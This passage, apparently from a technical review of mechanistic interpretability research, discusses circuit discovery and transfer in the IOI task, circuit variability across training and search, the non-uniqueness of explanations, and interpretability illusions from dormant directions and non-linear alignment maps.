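Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared seven versions of the IOI task, including passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. For each version, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts. They then tested each circuit on versions that differed from its own in one respect.

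When prompts included an extra mention of the indirect object, GPT-2 small answered 68% of them correctly, while two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered nearly all of them correctly. So not all language models have the weakness that Wang and colleagues exploited.

The circuits transferred in both directions in three of the 21 IOI comparisons across the three models, in only one direction in 14, and in neither direction in the four below.

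| Model | Versions A and B | On B: A's circuit | On B: B's own circuit | On A: B's circuit | On A: A's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 56% | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names, letters | 76% | 84% | 66% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Names, letters | 78% | 92% | 79% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Three people, extra mention | 91% | 98% | 73% | 98% |

The letters may cause trouble in all three models because the prompt now ends in "Person", which has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter. The simple induction algorithm would return these letters as possible continuations, so induction heads could contribute directly to the answer.

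Rai and colleagues consider failure in both directions their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for two versions. However, they count a drop as a failure if it exceeds the variation from resampling the test prompts for a fixed circuit. This threshold does not account for variation from the search, which can return a different circuit when run on other prompts of the same version. When they split the prompts for one version in half, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.58 (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit). The overlap was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four failed IOI pairs and would be about 0.03 for random circuits. The circuits in the failed pairs differ more than those from two halves of one version, but much of the difference could come from the search.

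Some of the results for GPT-2 small also support this. The circuit found on sentences where the giver comes first scored 85% on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 52% on them. On prompts with an extra mention of the indirect object, the giver-first circuit scored 89% and the circuit found on those prompts scored 56%. A circuit found on one version of the prompt can evidently miss edges that the model uses on that version, so a poor score on another version doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism has changed.

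The circuit from ordinary two-person sentences also transferred well to prompts with an extra mention, where it scored 61%. This agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads. Unlike the hand-made circuit, it did not outperform the model, probably because automatic circuits of this kind keep each selected edge at every token position, so the signal from the second "Mary" can pass through too.

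### Sorting the prompts before the search

A circuit search over a varied set of prompts can merge different mechanisms into one circuit without lowering the faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI sentences with repeated lists of names that the model had to continue. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit scored 24% on the lists, and the list circuit scored −47% on IOI, which is worse than ablating everything. A single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 63% on both tasks. It shared 39% of its edges with only the IOI circuit, 32% with only the list circuit and 27% with both.

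Their proposed method, data-driven circuit discovery, adds a step before the usual search:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, instead of averaging over all prompts first.
2. Group prompts with similar patterns of important edges.
3. Run an existing search method on each group to find its circuit.

They form the groups with a clustering algorithm that is not given each prompt's version. It completely separated prompts from different tasks. For pairs of versions of the same task, it worked best when neither version's circuit transferred to the other, which was the case for seven pairs across all the tasks they studied. In four of these pairs, different groups gave circuits that clearly covered different versions, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between versions in two of the seven. On the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently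 better than random grouping, even though the team had given the algorithm the number of versions.

Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and there is no established way to assign a new prompt to a group. If a group contains all the prompts with letters, for example, the model may be using a different algorithm for those prompts or the same algorithm on different inputs.

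*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic. It finds that the effect of rephrasing prompts on circuits is hard to reduce, and suggests that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task as people define it. The paper proposes instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. A circuit would then cover its task by definition, but the paper acknowledges that researchers lack a principled way to identify which prompts belong to the task.

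### Heads change during training

A circuit found in one model could also depend on chance details of that model's training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Heads that copy names emerged after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the IOI task. But the heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance stayed stable.

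To check whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues first analysed the circuit at the end of training. They then measured three connections at earlier points:

- from the Name Movers and copy suppression heads to the output;
- from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers;
- from the Induction and Duplicate Token heads to the S-Inhibition heads.

Each score compares the effect of ablating the named heads with the effect of ablating everything that could act at that step. The scores changed little once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads swapped roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the connection to the output. The larger models gave similar results.

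This is good evidence that the division of labour persists even when the individual heads change, but weaker evidence about the rules the heads follow. The team checked that the S-Inhibition heads use information about position, but a stable score could not show whether that information concerns the order of the names or their place relative to "and". Where scores are just above 50%, other heads could also contribute almost as much.

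Some differences between models matter for a causal model. The copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong one. According to Tigges and colleagues, they can help because both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that occurs more often. Larger Pythia models had Duplicate Token heads in their circuits, but the smallest one that learned the task did not. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.72 for IOI. All the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so their similarity may not extend to other families. Even within the GPT-2 family, Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at the next model up from GPT-2 small found that some heads that directly affect the answer do not attend to the two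 names.

Whether the algorithm is more stable than the heads therefore depends on whether the training stage or the prompt changes. Over training, the roles persisted while the heads filling them changed. When Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts within one model, the heads stayed the same but the three-step algorithm failed. The rough plan, in which some heads copy a name and others steer them away from repeated names, has held up better than the precise rule for choosing a name.

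### Shared heads and different algorithms

The components of the IOI circuit are not specific to names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds that the circuit shares most of its components with the circuit for a task in which the model must name the colour of one of three differently coloured objects described in the prompt. The IOI algorithm would not solve this task, because removing repeated colours would leave all three. A list of heads is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm, since the same heads can contribute to tasks that need different rules.

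By contrast, small models trained only on IOI solve the same task with a different algorithm. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the sentences to six symbols, such as a start marker, "Mary", "John", "John", a separator and the answer, "Mary". A one-layer model with one attention head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a one-layer model with two heads answered every sequence correctly.

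The first head attends to the two names at the start and raises the scores of both. The second mainly raises the score of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one. If *r* and *w* are the directions in the residual stream that favour the right and wrong names, the two outputs add up to roughly

$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r$$

so the wrong name cancels out. This is only approximate, because the second head also contributes something in the direction of the sum. Nothing here corresponds to S-Inhibition heads that tell later Name Movers where to look, since heads in the same layer cannot read each other's outputs.

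Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which works more like GPT-2 small. When he removed the first head's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and from the keys by about 27%. Where the second head attends therefore depends on the first head, much as GPT-2 small's Name Movers depend on the S-Inhibition heads, but the second head also copies information that the first has already gathered.

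Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a single task requires because those models have to do many tasks at once. His experiments are compatible with this, but he also gave the small models a much easier problem. Every training batch included all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy does not show that the models learned a rule that works on new sequences. He also did not test longer sequences, where an extra mention of "Mary" could show whether the two-head method fails in the same way as the circuit in GPT-2 small.

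## Is there only one circuit and one algorithm for a behaviour?

Adhikari's small models and GPT-2 small solve the IOI task with different algorithms, but they are different networks, so both explanations can be right. It is a bigger problem if two incompatible explanations of the *same* network pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine a single setting of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible one meets the same standards.

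Researchers use two strategies to explain a behaviour. In "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI task. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for an alignment between its variables and the network, as Mueller and colleagues did for the carry in addition. Both strategies end with a claim about where the network computes the behaviour and which algorithm it uses, but other locations or algorithms may also fit.

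### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The task was XOR, in which the network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network was a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three units each.

Following the first strategy, the team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "at least one input is 1". Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, or 45,543 in total. Following the second strategy, they tested two algorithms for XOR with interchange interventions. Both reached an IIA of 100%, with 159 perfect alignments in all.

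The number of readings is so large partly because the test for them is lenient. A reading only has to match the units' activations on ordinary inputs. Suppose a unit's activation is half the number of inputs that are 1. To read it as a logic gate, someone has to choose a cut-off above which the activation counts as 1:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at 0.25 | Cut-off at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
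| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut-off, the unit computes "at least one input is 1", and with the higher one it computes "both inputs are 1". If later units respond differently to all three activations, each reading merges two activations that have different effects, as the yes/no variable does in the example of the network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Interchange interventions can expose this mistake, but neither reading had to pass such a test.

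Interchange interventions leave far fewer candidates. In another XOR network, the first strategy produced 114,230 readings, while only four of the 56 XOR formulas listed for the second strategy passed. All four use the same two intermediate facts, whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. One formula is "at least one, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same computation with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two add a redundant step to these. The algorithm for this network was therefore nearly unique, although its location was not, because either of two units could carry "at least one". This near-uniqueness depends on simple alignments between units and variables. More flexible alignment maps, which the next section discusses, let many more algorithms pass.

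The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger than these networks but also have far more to learn, so we cannot tell from the toy results alone which effect is stronger in them.

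### Different edges, same function

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for alternative circuits for an induction task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control set of mixed words. In each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets, with newly drawn words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

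In the table, overlap is again the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The last column is about edges that ACDC selected for only one of the five sets of words. The team added these edges to those common to all five and measured how much accuracy improved. A figure of 90% means that the edges improved accuracy on other sets 90% as much as on their own.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit on other sets |
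|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, two runs on the same kind of words shared fewer than 40% of their edges, hardly more than runs on different kinds. Yet circuits from different runs on the same kind of words were almost equally accurate on each other's test prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets achieved nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The previous-token and induction heads were mostly in this core, so ACDC seems to have found the same copying mechanism each time, with different supporting edges.

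A method may find no difference because it can't detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the team's tests detected the difference.

But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while those found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words having more edges. When they swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, every model except the smallest gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is only limited evidence, because the stream at that position may already contain the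 answer.

Scoring methods can hide such gaps. Many studies, including that of Wang and colleagues, ablate whole components, which leaves in place connections that aren't part of the circuit. The core of Pythia 1.4B had an accuracy of about 97% under this node-level scoring, but only about 12% when just the core's own edges were kept. Node-level scoring alone would have made an incomplete core look like the whole circuit.

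A coarse description can also make different tasks look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for several tasks and found that, at one setting of EAP-IG in Gemma-2 models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic contained exactly the same components. For most pairs of tasks, circuits made up of individual neurons barely overlapped.

### Circuits chosen to be different

The circuits in the Pythia experiments differed by accident, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with little in common. They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small for the IOI task, then learned another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first, and set all the edges outside each circuit to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Both circuits gave the right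 name the higher score on every test sentence. After 20 searches, only 11 edges belonged to all 20 circuits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Their results show that many circuits can pass this test, but not that each one is an independent mechanism in the intact model. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the network, yet the model then chose the right name only 46% of the time. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

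The test is also easy to pass, because a circuit only has to score one name above the other. Chen and colleagues tried a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two criteria. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. A stricter criterion therefore rules out much, but not all, of the variety.

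The smallest circuit they found has three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time, which is surprising because head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, normally lowers the score of "Mary".

A likely explanation is that the circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head cannot distinguish between positions and has to attend equally to every word. "John" occurs twice, so the head should lower its score about twice as much as that of "Mary". Penalising each name once per mention works for the task, but the head does not do this in GPT-2 small. If this is right, a circuit can score well by following an algorithm that the intact model does not use. However, the head's known role does not explain why removing any one of the three edges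 from the full model hardly affected its accuracy, while removing any two cut it to about 31%.

### Self-repair and sums

Self-repair is one reason several circuits can pass the same test. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when an important attention head or layer is removed, other components often make up for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are an example. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference and head B adds 0.5, but B adds 2.5 whenever A is missing. A circuit with only A keeps 86% of the full model's logit difference of 3.5, and a circuit with only B keeps 71%. Both look like reasonable explanations, although the intact model relies mainly on A.

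Chen and colleagues' tests cannot rule out self-repair as an explanation for their circuits. They argue that backups only become active after an ablation, but they tested each circuit with every other edge set to zero, which is the kind of ablation that activates backups.

Many sufficient sets can also exist without repair if several components contribute to a sum. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that combine two facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. He selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and patched in their activations from a prompt that asked only for the first step. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this usually changed the preferred answer, in this example from "Paris" to "France". Patching 12 random neurons in the same way never changed it.

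Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. However, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets well. For example, if a model prefers "Paris" by 2 logits and each of the 12 neurons can reduce that preference by 0.6, any four neurons can reverse the answer. The group then splits into three sufficient sets, but they are not rival mechanisms because they all contribute to the same sum.

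The data fit this picture. Separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's preference for the right answer was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs an independent test.

### A unique smallest set

An exhaustive search can also find a single answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the choice of name at the end of an IOI sentence. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, all trained with one recipe but different random seeds. In each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in which name is repeated, so they have different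 answers. A subset passes if patching its outputs at the last word makes the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two. In each model, only one subset of that size passed. For the five models trained from different seeds, the team also tested all 10,296 pairs among each model's 144 heads, and only the pair already found was sufficient.

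This does not contradict the results of Chen and colleagues. He and colleagues left the rest of the network running and asked only which heads pass on the choice of name at the last word, so their sets don't show how the model detects the repeated name. Larger sets of heads can also meet their test. The answer is unique because they asked a narrow question and accepted only the smallest set.

The number of heads is also weak evidence of which algorithm a model uses. When the threshold was raised from 90% to 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. A small shift in how strongly each head contributes could cause this even if the rules stayed the same. The heads' contributions clearly differ between models, but these experiments do not show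 that the models follow different algorithms.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

There is better evidence of different algorithms for modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 gives 2. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers around circles and adds them as rotations. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) named this method the Clock and found that other, equally accurate networks use a different method, named the Pizza.

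- **Clock.** Turn by 5 hours and then by 9. This comes to 14 hours, which is 2 o'clock.
- **Pizza.** Take the point halfway between 5 and 9 on the clock face. It lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock.

The Pizza has a weakness. The point halfway between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which lies in no direction at all. A network that uses it therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. If there are *p* numbers in all, circle *k* adds roughly the following to the score of a possible answer *c* for the inputs *a* and *b*:

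$$\text{Clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The extra factor in the Pizza depends on the difference between the inputs, so the right answer should score lower when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circles. If a network uses the Clock, the score should be about the same for all pairs of numbers with the same sum. Zhong and colleagues used these predictions to tell the networks apart. They found that small changes to the training set-up could lead to a different algorithm, and that some networks ran more than one in parallel.

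Researchers can tell from measurements on a given network whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, so modular addition is not a failure of identifiability. But the example shows that they cannot assume an algorithm found in one network also describes another, equally accurate network.

### Treating several circuits as one explanation

One reply is that a circuit and an algorithm are different things, so many circuits may carry out the same algorithm. The two-variable model of induction fits both the circuit with shifted keys and the one with pointer arithmetic. This reply explains the Pythia circuits and Yavuz's neurons well, since different parts contribute to the same computation in those cases. It doesn't explain the XOR readings, where the circuit stays the same and the algorithm varies, or the three-edge IOI circuit if that circuit counts mentions.

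*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. On this definition, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" count as one interpretation of an XOR network, because any unit that encodes a fact also encodes its negation. If a unit can be read as "at least one" under one cut-off and "both" under another, the two readings still count as different interpretations.

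Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a method that does not require anyone to state the algorithm:

1. Create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should not affect the algorithm.
2. Take two variants of one model and a variant of the other. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one into those of another.
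3. Record whether the two variants of the same model are closer to each other than to the variant of the other model. Repeat this many times, in both directions.

If the models share an interpretation, variants of the same model should be closer only about half the time. The method converts this frequency into a score called congruity, which is 1 if they are closer half the time and 0 if they are always closer.

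They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a network that sorts and one that counts.

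For the IOI task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier evidence that the two families have somewhat different circuits for the task. But the families also differ in their training data and architecture, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The method also needs a circuit to create variants, so a mistake about which components matter would affect the score.

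### Ranking the rivals

Another reply accepts that several explanations may pass the tests and looks for reasons to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, open with a real case. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the same model on the same algorithmic task, and both explanations seemed valid, but they contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to the philosophy of science for criteria, which include the following:

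- **Simplicity.** This can mean the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- **Scope.** An explanation has wide scope if it connects observations, so that it makes them more probable together than their separate probabilities would suggest.
- **Fruitfulness.** A fruitful explanation gives a high probability to new observations that played no part in forming it.

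For scope, they give the formula

$$\mathrm{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right]$$

where *E* is the explanation and the *x*ᵢ are the observations. The value is zero if the explanation treats each observation as unrelated to the others. A table that lists a separate answer for every prompt would score zero, while a rule that covers all the prompts can score higher.

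Testing new predictions is the most useful of these criteria for circuits. Such tests distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, and they showed that the position signal in GPT-2 small depends on the word "and" as well as the order of the names. They also count against the three-edge circuit as an account of the intact model. That circuit is much simpler than Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, but it implies that cutting head 10.7's direct connection to the output should weaken the model's preference for the right name. In Wang and colleagues' path patching, the preference became stronger.

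Predictions can also narrow down the 85 perfect XOR circuits. All of them give the right outputs when run alone, but they lead to different predictions about which units matter. Researchers can test these by changing a unit in the intact network and checking whether the output changes. If two units are true duplicates, this test cannot distinguish between them, and the right explanation is that the network has both.

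Simplicity is a less reliable way to choose between explanations. Its three measures can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a completely different one.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which assume different basic quantities but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict GPT-2 small's answers to ordinary IOI sentences could use any of Chen and colleagues' circuits. The choice matters for editing the model, though, because different circuits imply that different edges can be removed safely.

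## Can a wrong causal model pass the tests?

Méloux and colleagues counted perfect alignments only in networks that compute XOR. An alignment can also score well when the network does not use the proposed variable. The patch may activate a normally inactive part of the network, or a very flexible alignment may perform the algorithm's computation itself.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the first problem with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

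$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when an experimenter patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

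| What the patch replaces | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first value | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second value | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third value | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The mixture is a single direction that points equally along the first two values. The two runs differ along this direction because their first values differ by 4. The patch adds the difference along this direction, which raises both values by 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the mixture carried the input, although the network normally sends nothing through the second value.

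The same can happen in an MLP layer, where a matrix *W* converts the hidden activations into the layer's output. Let *d* be a disconnected direction and *q* a dormant one, both of length one and at right angles. If $a_b$ and $a_c$ are the activations on the base and counterfactual inputs, patching along the equal mixture changes the layer's output by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[(a_c - a_b)\cdot d\,\big]\; W q$$

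The size of the change comes from *d*, and its effect on later layers comes from *q*. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. The layer reads the residual stream, so its activations will vary with the information the stream carries, including along disconnected directions. Its output matrix can write almost anything to the stream, so some direction in its activations will produce a signal similar to the one passing between the components. Neither condition requires the layer to take part in the computation.

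### The position signal in an MLP layer

In the IOI circuit, the layer 8 MLP lies on the position signal's path from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position in this MLP's hidden activations at the final "to", and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name.

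| What the patch replaces | MLP layer: drop in logit difference | MLP layer: wrong name chosen | Residual stream: drop in logit difference | Residual stream: wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the rest | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

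A drop of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The readable part of a direction in the MLP layer is the part that the output matrix passes on. In the residual stream, it is the part that can affect the queries of the three Name Movers, although other heads may use the rest.

Patching the direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the logit difference. But patching the whole layer, which transfers all of its information about the position, slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

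Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that did not occur in training. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

The layer could still contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, and the patch would then change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, because their argument predicts a working direction in nearly every MLP layer on such a path, and it would be surprising if all those layers held cancelling pairs.

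### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such directions an interpretability illusion. In their reply, Wu and colleagues reject the term and argue that the test for it can fail a good explanation. They apply the test to the third hidden value of the copying network, which both sides agree really carries the input. If a patch from 5 into 1 uses only the readable part of that direction, the output rises to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change.

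This objection is weaker than it looks. By the same calculation, the misleading mixture keeps 40%, so the test does rank the two directions wrongly. But Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the readable part to length one. They expect the rescaling to increase the loss, but in this example it restores the full effect for both directions. The copying network has only one readable direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish between any candidates. The MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 readable directions, and there the test gave very different results for different directions.

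Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that a network's activations vary along certain directions because of its inputs, and that these directions can overlap with those that later layers ignore. A representation spread over many units will therefore often have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that Makelov and colleagues' MLP directions are common, but think these directions reflect how the network represents information.

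They also dispute the evidence from the IOI task. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find the variable. A percentage drop in the logit difference can exaggerate a small effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the wrong one 49.5%, lowering the right name's probability to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. In GPT-2 small, however, a 46.7% drop lowers the logit difference by about 1.6 on average, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would reverse the answer. Still, a researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected this direction.

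In another experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again depended on the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. An empty model, which only returns the other prompt's answer, would also pass such a test.

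The two groups' measurements largely agree, since Wu and colleagues also found the position in the residual stream but hardly at all in the MLP layer. They disagree about what counts as a variable in the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden values in the copying network can make the misleading direction look like the natural one. Their argument therefore depends on treating attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful units, which they defend on the grounds that these components do different jobs. For a causal model of what the intact network does, the result for the whole MLP layer is hard to dismiss, because the direction shows only that the layer can be made to send a position signal, not that it normally sends one.

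### Aligning any algorithm with any network

DAS uses only linear alignment maps, although the theory also allows reversible non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without further limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
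2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The result covers the interventions researchers normally use, whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind. The proof builds the map layer by layer. Under the second condition, the activations determine the input, so the map can place the algorithm's variable in one unit and keep all the information still needed in the spare units. After a swap, the map converts the result back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

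Suppose a network adds 17 and 25 without using a carry variable. An unlimited map could identify which numbers are being added, put a 1 in a slot labelled "carry" and store the rest elsewhere. When the experimenter changes the 1 to 0, the map computes that the school method would now give 32 and returns activations that make the network output 32. The test succeeds because the map has done the addition.

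The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used reversible neural networks of different sizes as maps. In the first task, a small multi-layer perceptron decided whether two pairs of inputs were either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most complex map reached more than 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

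An algorithm that only copies the first input before computing the answer failed the test, staying at about 50% with all the maps. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, because the first input seems to be present in the activations.

The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and intervened at the middle layer. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver's name comes first or second.

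| Alignment map | Results during the training of Pythia 410M |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and comes close to perfect at the end |

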